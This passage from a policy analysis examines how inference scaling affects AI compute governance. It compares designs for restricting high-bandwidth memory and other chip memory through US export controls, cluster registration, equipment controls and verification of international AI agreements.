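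For language models, the best evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Kaplan, of Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better), doesn't capture what the later training adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

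Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer thinking at about the same time, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

It is less clear whether developers can repeat the cycle many times, as DeepMind did with Go. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no AI company had visibly made this work for language models. He also cites reports that xAI trained Grok 4 using about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, without a clear gain in performance. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions have become more favourable, because models are getting smaller for the amount of training they receive and good reasoning is getting cheaper to generate. But the public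 data don't show whether any company is running such a cycle.

Smaller models would also help a country with slow memory, since they have fewer weights to read. Nicholas Roberts and colleagues argue that developers who plan to generate many answers per question should train on more text than the usual rules recommend, in a paper summarised in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026).

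Generating data is mostly decode, but an operator can use very large batches, as with rollouts. At 6,300 tokens a second each, 1,000 950PRs could generate a trillion tokens in under two days and 45 trillion, as many as DeepSeek used to train V4.1-Flash, in 83 days. Producing enough text is therefore not much of an obstacle even without HBM, but producing good text is harder. Ord notes that the internet has about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI trained GPT-4 on, yet developers still complain of a shortage of good data. Generated data helps most in mathematics and programming, where software can discard wrong answers.

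The developer then has to train on the data, which takes the same kind of hardware as any other training. Distilling a rival's stronger model also requires that model's answers, which more hardware can't supply, as in Z.ai's case.

### AI agents that do AI research

If agents can do the work of AI researchers, a country with a lot of inference hardware could in effect employ more researchers. The agents could look for better training methods, write the code and analyse the results. Somala argues that even a small initial advantage in inference could then compound, because each discovery would make the agents more productive.

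Models have become much better at this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on one test, AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and achieved nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models' research skills were also getting harder to measure.

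Estimates of how much AI speeds up actual progress differ considerably. METR also studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and most of the METR staff involved thought the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

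The figure is smaller partly because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments. Agents that make the coding ten times as fast would make the whole project 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of additional inference could more than double its speed.

For a country short of HBM, only part of the work of AI research agents moves easily to other memory. Agents spend much of their time reading code and results, which is prefill and suits slow memory. Their reasoning and writing is decode, which suits it less. Their experiments are often training runs, which compete with the country's main training run for its best chips. Agents also depend on the quality of the model behind them, so the companies with the best models probably gain most. AI research could become the most important use of inference if agents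 eventually find large improvements without much computing power for experiments, but there is little public evidence of that so far.

### The case for limiting training

Each of these uses of inference depends on an already trained model, and better training makes each unit of inference more productive. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on training and the same on inference. Doubling the inference doubles the model's output. Doubling the training does too, because the better model needs less inference for the same work, so doubling both would quadruple the output. A country that can expand only its inference doesn't get the gain from more training.

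Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated that if computing power grew more slowly, the length of task AI can complete would grow proportionally more slowly. This result follows partly from their assumption that AI cannot speed up software research enough to keep progress going without more computing power.

If algorithms improve about sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) roughly estimates, a developer with a tenth of its rivals' training compute would reach a given capability only about 15 months after them, assuming it learns of the same improvements. That delay could still matter a lot if the main risks appear first in the most capable models. Governments and companies could use the time to test those models, repair software that the models could attack, or agree on rules.

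Heavy inference could provide some warning. Ord suggests that the first systems to match people at a job may cost so much to run that researchers and officials can study them before companies deploy them widely. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so the time to study them might be short.

This argument supports a general limit on training better than it supports an HBM control against one country. American developers can buy all the HBM they can afford, so a control on sales to China doesn't delay the most capable American models or any dangers that appear in them first. It only delays China in getting similar models. The control also affects training indirectly, by reducing China's supply of good chips and slowing its rollouts, while pretraining itself works fairly well with slower memory.

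### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, limits on training no longer affect who can use the model, and the only remaining limit is having enough hardware to run it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a lot of hardware outside those companies could run open-weight models.

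Somala regards releasing an American model that is better than anything China already has as a transfer of technology to China. Competition then shifts from building models to deploying them, where China may be stronger. The argument now applies in both directions, because DeepSeek publishes models that come close to American ones on some tests. HBM controls limit how many copies of DeepSeek's V4-Pro a Chinese company can run after downloading it, and how fast they run.

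Having a model's weights is worth less if getting the best results from it takes a lot of inference. Ord's original essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), says that rapid growth in inference during deployment would lower the importance of open-weight models. By October, Ord had weakened this to "somewhat lower". A user who needs 100 times as much inference per task pays mostly for hardware and saves little by getting the weights for free. A control that limits inference hardware would then affect large-scale use more than one that limits training.

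The exception is someone who needs a model for only a few tasks. The larger budget in AISI's tests was 50 million tokens per task. At the earlier figure of 16 cents per million output tokens on Nvidia's GB300, generating that many with DeepSeek's V4 would cost about $8. The two Intel LPDDR cards that can hold V4-Pro, which use no HBM, would take about 16 days to generate them for one user. V4 might not do as well as the models AISI tested, but trying it would cost very little.

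Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla's results count against this, since every group of models stopped improving before closing a gap that large. Making many attempts and keeping only the ones that work might close more of the gap, but Ruiloba Portilla didn't test this.

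### How the answer depends on the aim

Abundant inference makes it harder for a government to slow a rival's frontier models. The rival can run rollouts and data generation on chips with other memory and keep its HBM chips for the rest of training. On some tasks, it can also make up for perhaps a tenfold shortfall in training compute by letting its models think longer. But it can't get everything a larger training run would give it, and the leading country can use inference in the same ways. An HBM control can therefore still preserve some of the lead, at least while the rival also lacks powerful processors.

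It isn't clear that this is the American aim. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a finished chip with HBM, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the policy could allow Chinese companies to buy just under a million H200s. They write that the policy doesn't settle whether the United States wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops.

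If the aim is to limit economic or military use, the total amount of inference matters most, so each chip that runs inference well enough without HBM directly weakens the control. The control still has some effect, because Huawei's entire 2026 output, including the 950PR, is under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. But armed forces can take priority over civilian users. If China's total inference fell by half, its military could probably still run every agent it considered important, and businesses would bear the shortage.

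Somala wants the United States to control inference hardware more tightly for this reason, citing Nvidia's H20 as an example. Nvidia weakened the chip's processor to comply with export rules but gave it 96 GB of HBM at 4 TB/s, so at its peak it generates about 20% more tokens a second than the H100. Somala also argues that if China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference as America. That assumes American companies would not adopt the same methods, many of which DeepSeek has published. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht argues that banning inference chips would shift US policy from disrupting China's frontier development to limiting its use of AI, and that this shift might provoke China.

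HBM controls do very little to prevent misuse by small groups, which need only a few chips and could rent them or buy cards with other memory. The controls might delay the first release of an open-weight model with a dangerous capability. After that release, other safeguards would be needed, such as better-protected computer systems or checks by companies that sell DNA.

An agreement to pause AI development would face a different problem, because inspectors would need to know what people are doing with their chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, and requiring approval for training above 10²². Ruiloba Portilla thinks such limits remain useful but should account for gains from inference. If more inference can make up for a tenfold cut in training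 compute, a limit has to be about ten times lower than the amount of training it is meant to guard against.

Inspectors who counted only HBM would miss large training runs. Cerebras and its partners pretrained Jais 2 70B without HBM, using about 9 × 10²³ operations. That is just under the threshold for the proposed ban and 90 times the level that would require approval. A thousand 950PR chips running at 40% of their peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about two months.

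Rented chips would add to the difficulty. Tang and Tran report that if a user could split a job among ten clusters, officials might have to monitor jobs a tenth as large as the ones that worry them, which would subject many more innocent users to monitoring.

Even inspectors who found all the chips would have trouble distinguishing rollouts for a new model from answers to ordinary users, since the chips generate both by decoding. They would need information from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing power and how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic has released its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them, but a pause would require the same access in every participating country.

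## How rules on memory could be written

A government that wants to restrict memory has to decide what to measure. US export rules already use more than one measure of memory, but the newest rule, which covers renting chips abroad, does not take memory into account.

### What US rules count now

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted HBM as part of its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Since 31 December 2024, exporters have needed a licence to send China any HBM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of stack area. The Bureau set the limit by area so that it would still apply if a chip used more, smaller stacks. All HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit.

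The limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre separates HBM from other memory by a wide margin. An HBM4 stack with 1,638 GB/s would fall below it only if the stack covered more than 819 square millimetres, the size of a very large processor. An LPDDR5 module with 51 GB/s would exceed it only if the module were smaller than about 26 square millimetres, and real modules are several times larger.

The definition includes any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so it should also apply to custom stacked DRAM that a company sells separately. High-bandwidth flash is a harder case because it can be as fast as HBM but isn't DRAM, and the definition doesn't mention flash.

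The restriction applies to Samsung and SK Hynix because it covers foreign-made HBM that depends on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's default is to refuse licences for Chinese companies and to approve them for the Chinese operations of companies from most other countries.

When HBM is already packaged with a processor, exporters have to assess the processor rather than the memory. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. Huawei's two Ascend 950 chips would each score 8,000. Under the 2024 text, a data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is lower but its performance is high enough for its area. Judging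 a package by its processor left a gap, because the same HBM could face looser restrictions once a company had attached it to a weak processor.

Nvidia's H20 also showed the limits of judging a chip by its processor. Its TPP is about 2,370, too low for the processor thresholds, but it has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. The government did not publish a numerical limit. That summer, it agreed to grant licences.

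The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lets officials consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Total DRAM bandwidth includes HBM, GDDR and any other DRAM the processor reads, wherever it sits, but not SRAM.

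An exporter also has to meet several conditions that have nothing to do with memory:

- The total TPP it ships to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers of the same product.
- Its sales can't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.
- The buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment.

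These terms could supply China with more HBM inside finished chips than Huawei uses, while the US would still refuse to sell China separate HBM stacks. The policy could allow just under a million H200s, according to an estimate cited earlier. Each has 141 GB of HBM, so a million would contain about 141 million GB. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's HBM chips for 2026 contain about 86 million GB.

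The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipments. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes earlier guidance, from May 2026, confirming that chips Chinese companies own abroad need licences wherever the chips are located.

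The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 220 of its B300s. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, but a run of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. The calculation does not include memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100. The two chips have the same processor, but the H200's memory is 43% faster and much larger. The rule also excludes separately sold HBM, which the 2024 restriction already covers.

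The remote-access rule may still change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect comments on the threshold and on how the rule treats linked data centres. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence.

### Restricting HBM itself

A restriction on HBM is the easiest of these rules to enforce because the three main makers of HBM sell to a fairly short list of customers. An exporter can calculate bandwidth per square millimetre from a data sheet without knowing what software the customer will run.

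Controls on HBM also affect little harmless hardware, since phones and ordinary computers don't use it. Some HBM goes into scientific computers and networking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that some also goes into consumer electronics, and wrote a temporary licence that lets companies sell those products anywhere.

Because the restriction is so precise, it misses every other kind of memory. A designer can't make HBM slow enough to avoid the restriction without losing the reason to buy it, but can switch to LPDDR or GDDR. The limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre leaves a fair amount of room for that. A processor with 800 square millimetres of memory around it, all just below the limit, would have 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, the same as Huawei's 950PR.

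The restriction also loses force as Chinese companies learn to make HBM. Until then, it mostly raises the price of fast decode in China.

### Limiting total memory bandwidth

A government could instead limit the total bandwidth of each chip it allows companies to export, whatever type of memory the chip uses, such as HBM or LPDDR. This would directly restrict decode speed. The requirement for the H20 came close to such a limit.

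A limit on memory bandwidth would do little to restrict prefill or pretraining, which depend more on the processor. A limit of 4 TB/s would allow Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which has about half that bandwidth but a processor more than twice as fast as a B300's.

Setting the limit is difficult because harmless graphics cards can have more memory bandwidth than specialised AI chips. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card has slightly more than the 950PR, so a limit low enough to stop exports of chips like the 950PR would also stop exports of high-end cards for designers and film studios. Intel's Crescent Island, which is built for inference, has under 1 TB/s and would fall well below the limit.

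SRAM is harder to write a rule for. Leaving it out would exempt the Cerebras wafer, the fastest decode chip on sale. But counting all SRAM would cover a huge number of everyday chips, because ordinary processors use it for their caches, and a graphics chip's cache can move several terabytes a second. Counting SRAM only on chips with a lot of it wouldn't fix this, because some server processors have more cache than the 512 MB on Groq's LP30.

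Officials would have to decide whether to measure a stacked design's memory bandwidth inside the stack or at the main processor. Most of the bandwidth that Qualcomm advertises for its planned AI250 card stays inside the memory stack, so the figure at the processor would be far lower. The Bureau of Industry and Security has dealt with a similar question about DRAM that a chip reads over a link. It requires exporters to count any of that traffic as memory bandwidth if they don't count it as interconnect bandwidth.

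Chip exporters would do most of the enforcement, and laboratories would check their figures. Designers could easily stay under the limit by fitting fewer or slower memory chips, but each reduction would make the product slower at decode. The limit would also give designers a reason to pair a very fast processor with slow memory, as the earlier processor limits gave Nvidia a reason to pair a weak processor with fast memory in the H20.

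### Scoring compute and memory together

The terms for the H200 cover both kinds of chip because they set separate ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth. The Rubin CPX would have a TPP of about 120,000, nearly six times the ceiling. Qualcomm's AI200 has about 7.4 TB/s of LPDDR bandwidth, by the rack figures given earlier, so it would exceed the memory ceiling even though it contains no HBM. Qualcomm's plan to make slower versions for China is consistent with this.

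Separate ceilings on compute and DRAM bandwidth work better than a single score that multiplies the two. A Cerebras wafer reads almost nothing from DRAM, so one of the world's most powerful chips would get a combined score near zero. With separate ceilings, it would exceed the compute ceiling regardless of its bandwidth. Cerebras advertised 62.5 PFLOPS for an earlier wafer, and even a tenth of that at 16 bits would be a TPP of 100,000.

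Another rule from January 2026 combines the two measures, according to JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles. The rule puts a 25% tariff on certain chips imported into the United States, including those with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and total DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The H200 fits these ranges. Such narrow ranges can identify a particular product for a tariff, but they would work poorly as a security control because a faster chip would fall outside them.

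The January terms require exporters to report how much DRAM is packaged with the processor, but no amount of memory disqualifies a chip. Crescent Island's 480 GB would therefore not affect its treatment under the terms.

A combined rule covers more harmless hardware than a restriction on HBM. Under the 2024 text, a graphics card with a TPP of 4,800 or more comes under the export rules even if its maker doesn't sell it for data centres. An exporter may be able to send such a card to China after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security, so the rule mainly adds work for exporters.

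The levels of the ceilings matter at least as much as the choice of measures. A chip just under both ceilings could have 2.6 times the computing power of Huawei's 950DT and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth, so Chinese buyers would have good reason to want it. But Huawei plans 9.6 TB/s for the 960DT in 2027, almost 50% above the American ceiling on memory bandwidth. If Huawei can get enough HBM to make the 960DT in volume, Chinese customers will be able to buy more bandwidth at home than the ceiling allows. If it can't, the ceiling will still matter for customers who can't get a 960DT.

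### Registering clusters by their memory

Governments can also make the owners of large clusters register them, wherever the chips came from. The usual threshold is based on computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that a 2023 US executive order required reports on clusters that had fast networking and could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, about as many as 100,000 H100s. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement would require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s.

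In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at the institute, proposes adding memory to that agreement. The proposal would also require registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of HBM, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

Some chips have a lot of memory for their computing power, so a cluster of them can stay below a compute threshold and still hold a much larger model than the threshold's designers had in mind. This matters when a developer trains one model across many small sites connected by the internet. Each site or small group of sites needs a copy of the model, and a site with little memory can hold only a small one. Training a small model with a very large amount of computation wastes much of that computation. Splitting a larger model between sites adds traffic, and the software has to compress the data it sends, which reduces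 accuracy.

Rahman estimates that the memory limit would cut the largest model one unregistered site could train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. At that size, the site would have about 14 bytes of memory per weight, in line with the 12 to 16 bytes needed for training. A developer would need about five times as many sites to reach the same model quality. The hardware for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more, adding roughly $15 million to the $31 million Rahman estimates it would cost without the limit.

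That is too little to stop a large company or a government, as Rahman acknowledges. The extra sites may matter more than the money. Each one needs equipment, premises and staff, so there is another chance that inspectors will find the operation or an employee will report it. Rahman therefore recommends the limit alongside chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

The 50% figure is a rough estimate from a simulator that Rahman fitted to experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies of the model. The largest published run of this type trained a model with 72 billion weights and used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ operations. With many more copies, the method could work better or worse than the simulator estimates.

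The limit constrains training much more than inference. At half a byte per weight, 1,280 GB could hold a model with over two trillion weights and leave some room for KV caches. A small unregistered cluster could therefore run almost any open-weight model available today. The limit is reasonable if the aim is to prevent secret training, but it would do little for a government worried about how models are used.

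Rahman expects the burden on others to be small, since a server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of HBM and rendering farms use GDDR. This is less true of newer hardware. A server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips has 1,536 GB of HBM, so its owner would have to register it, even though it has less computing power than 16 H100s. In one passage of the paper, Rahman describes the requirement as applying only to clusters with 4,000 GB or more, which conflicts with the proposed limit and understates the burden.

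### What a limit on HBM capacity leaves out

Counting only HBM would give an LPDDR cluster a memory score of zero. Two of Qualcomm's AI200 cards hold 1,536 GB, more than Rahman's limit, but none of it would count. The memory in Huawei's 950PR would not count either, if Epoch AI is right about it. LPDDR chips tend to have a lot of capacity for their speed, which is the property that led Rahman to propose a memory limit.

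Counting all the memory attached directly to AI chips would be more consistent. The rule would then cover the AI200, but also some rendering farms, since 14 RTX PRO 6000 cards together have 1,344 GB. Officials could exempt farms whose owners show that they use the cards for rendering. Reviewing these exemptions would take some work, but probably less than revising the rule each time a new type of memory becomes popular.

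Even a count of all such memory would miss data stored elsewhere, such as the weights of Jais 2, which Cerebras kept outside its wafers during pretraining. Counting the memory of host servers as well would include too many ordinary machines, because many companies have 1,280 GB, or twenty 64 GB modules, in one database server. A compute threshold is still the better way to find a Cerebras cluster, because a single wafer probably exceeds the proposed limit.

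### Controlling the equipment that makes memory

The remaining option is to restrict the machines that make memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule includes several such controls. One covers machines that etch the deep holes for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in an HBM stack, if they cut faster than 7 micrometres a minute, keep the depth even to within 2% across a wafer, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Another covers machines that detect when grinding or etching has exposed the ends of the vias. The rule also restricts software for designing several dies and their package together.

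Other controls apply to factories that make advanced DRAM of any kind. Under the 2024 text, DRAM is advanced if each memory cell occupies less than 0.0019 square micrometres or if a chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Under the density test, a 16-gigabit die is advanced if it is smaller than about 56 square millimetres. These thresholds may have changed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended parts of the rule the following month.

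Restricting stacking equipment slows HBM production but does not affect LPDDR, so on its own it encourages companies to switch to LPDDR. Restricting DRAM equipment affects HBM, LPDDR and GDDR, because all three start as DRAM wafers. Of the five designs, it is the only one that can reduce the supply of Chinese LPDDR.

It also affects the largest amount of harmless hardware, since CXMT's DRAM goes mainly into phones, computers and servers. Slowing CXMT's growth during a worldwide memory shortage would raise prices for people who have nothing to do with AI. Stacking equipment also has other uses, such as making camera sensors, but restricting it would do less harm.

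Enforcement depends on other governments. The rule exempts companies in 33 countries from some of its licence requirements for equipment, leaving those countries to apply their own controls. The 33 include Japan, the Netherlands and Austria. The bonding-machine makers BESI and EV Group are based in the Netherlands and Austria respectively, so American officials can't easily restrict their machines on their own.

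A Chinese factory can stay below the DRAM thresholds by making older, less dense memory. It gets fewer gigabytes from each wafer and uses more power, but the chips still work. The controls also have little effect on machines CXMT already owns, except to make them harder to repair and upgrade. Equipment controls therefore take years to have much effect, whereas a ban on HBM sales can cause a shortage as soon as customers use up their stocks.

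### The five designs applied to four chips

The next table applies each design to real products. The bandwidth and combined rows use the January 2026 ceilings, and the cluster rows use Rahman's 1,280 GB. The RTX PRO 6000 has a TPP of about 8,000, based on Nvidia's advertised speed.

| Design | HBM accelerator (Nvidia B300) | LPDDR inference chip (Qualcomm AI200) | GDDR graphics card (Nvidia RTX PRO 6000) | SRAM chip (Cerebras wafer) |
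|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM restriction | Covers its memory before packaging | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Over: 8,000 GB/s | Over: about 7,400 GB/s | Under: about 1,800 GB/s | Under: SRAM doesn't count |
| Combined compute and memory | Over on both | Over on memory | Under on both | Over on compute |
| Cluster registration, HBM only | From 5 chips | Never | Never | Never |
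| Cluster registration, all accelerator memory | From 5 chips | From 2 cards | From 14 cards | From 30 wafers |
| Equipment controls | Slow Chinese HBM | Slow Chinese LPDDR if they cover ordinary DRAM | Slow Chinese GDDR if they cover ordinary DRAM | No effect through memory |

The combined rule works best, since it catches all three data-centre products and leaves the graphics card eligible for a licence. It improves on a bandwidth limit only by catching the Cerebras wafer. That matters little for China at the moment, because TSMC makes the wafers and the compute thresholds already restrict them. A rule that counted only DRAM bandwidth would be adequate as long as such thresholds remained in place.

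The HBM restriction can stop a Chinese company from buying HBM for its own processor, which the finished-chip rules can't do, so the two kinds of rule complement each other. The restriction looks weak in the table because three of the four products don't use HBM, but a government that replaced it with a combined score for finished chips would give up its main means of limiting Huawei's 950DT.

### Chips made entirely in China

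The rules on exported memory and finished chips can't stop a Chinese company from combining a Chinese processor with Chinese LPDDR, because no restricted component crosses a border. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, Huawei already does this on a large scale. Extending the HBM restriction to LPDDR wouldn't change this. It would mainly hurt Chinese phone makers and their foreign suppliers, and CXMT could supply AI chip makers before phone makers.

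A government that wants to limit such chips has to restrict something else they need, such as manufacturing equipment. Controls on DRAM equipment affect CXMT's LPDDR, and controls on processor equipment affect SMIC. Controls on processor equipment seem more useful, since every AI chip needs a processor whatever memory it uses, and LPDDR is plentiful compared with SMIC's advanced capacity. Limiting SMIC would also restrict chips with Chinese or smuggled HBM.

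A Chinese designer could also have a foreign factory make its processor, then combine it with Chinese LPDDR. The November 2026 rule makes this harder by tightening the checks that chip factories and packaging companies have to make. They have to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips for data centres, and Morrison Foerster report that the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer isn't approved.

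The third is access to rented chips. A Chinese developer with plenty of domestic inference hardware may still want to use Nvidia's systems abroad for training, and the remote-access rule limits that use. The rule's compute-only threshold is reasonable for pretraining, which depends mostly on computing power. For inference, it treats chips with very different memory as equal, so it would be more accurate to add a second threshold for total DRAM bandwidth, which the January terms already define.

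Each of these measures has its own enforcement problems. Ansari points out that export controls depend on officials being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. The remote-access rule covers renting, but it depends on what exporters and data-centre operators know about their customers.

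### Counting HBM to verify an agreement

An international agreement to limit AI would need a way to estimate how many AI chips each country has. Inspectors could base the estimate on the number of HBM stacks a country makes or imports, because few factories make HBM and it has few uses outside AI chips.

US rules already contain a small version of such a count. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets companies from the United States and certain allies send slower types of HBM, below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, to packaging sites in China without a licence. If a Chinese company or another outside firm runs the site, the sender must compare the number of stacks it sent with the number in the chips that come back. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the sender must stop shipping until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report the discrepancy if it can't explain it within 60 days.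 The method works because the sender knows both numbers, but it doesn't cover smuggled HBM or HBM made in China.

An estimate of a country's chip count based on its HBM stacks depends heavily on which chips use the stacks. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's 750,000 working HBM chips for 2026 contain about 4.7 million stacks. From the stacks alone, inspectors would infer 590,000 chips if they assumed eight stacks per chip, as in the 910C, or 1.18 million if they assumed four, as in the 950DT. They could correct this error by examining a sample of chips to learn the mix.

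No such correction would account for the 750,000 950PRs if they contain no HBM. By the shares calculated earlier, even a perfect count of HBM would then miss half of Huawei's chips, with 43% of the total computing power and 31% of the total memory bandwidth. The count would therefore indicate a country's capacity for decode more accurately than its capacity for prefill or pretraining. The error would grow if an agreement limited HBM, because countries would have more reason to build chips without it.

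Inspectors couldn't solve the problem by counting LPDDR as well. At 128 GB each, 750,000 950PR chips contain 96 million GB, as much as eight million phones with 12 GB each. Phone makers sell over a billion phones a year, so inspectors wouldn't notice that quantity in the ordinary trade in memory.

Counting processors would be better than counting HBM, because AI chips need processors whatever memory they use. Inspectors could monitor the wafers that SMIC and other manufacturers process for AI chips, but they would need to know how many of the dies work and to account for the phone processors SMIC also makes. Counting HBM would still be a useful check, because if a country declared far fewer AI chips with HBM than its HBM stacks could supply, inspectors would know to look for the rest.

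Once inspectors had found the chips, they would need to record the chips' specifications as well as their number. The laboratories that test H200 shipments have to confirm each chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and packaged DRAM capacity. A treaty registry could record the same four figures, along with each chip's SRAM and any memory outside the package. Inspectors could then estimate separately how much pretraining and how much decode a country's chips could do.

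Measuring what the chips are doing is further off. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations and memory accesses, which could in principle help distinguish pretraining from decode. But Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's built-in software may be able to alter them. Ansari cites estimates that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough chips. Until then, inspectors would depend on counting hardware, and a count limited to HBM would miss more hardware as other memory became common.
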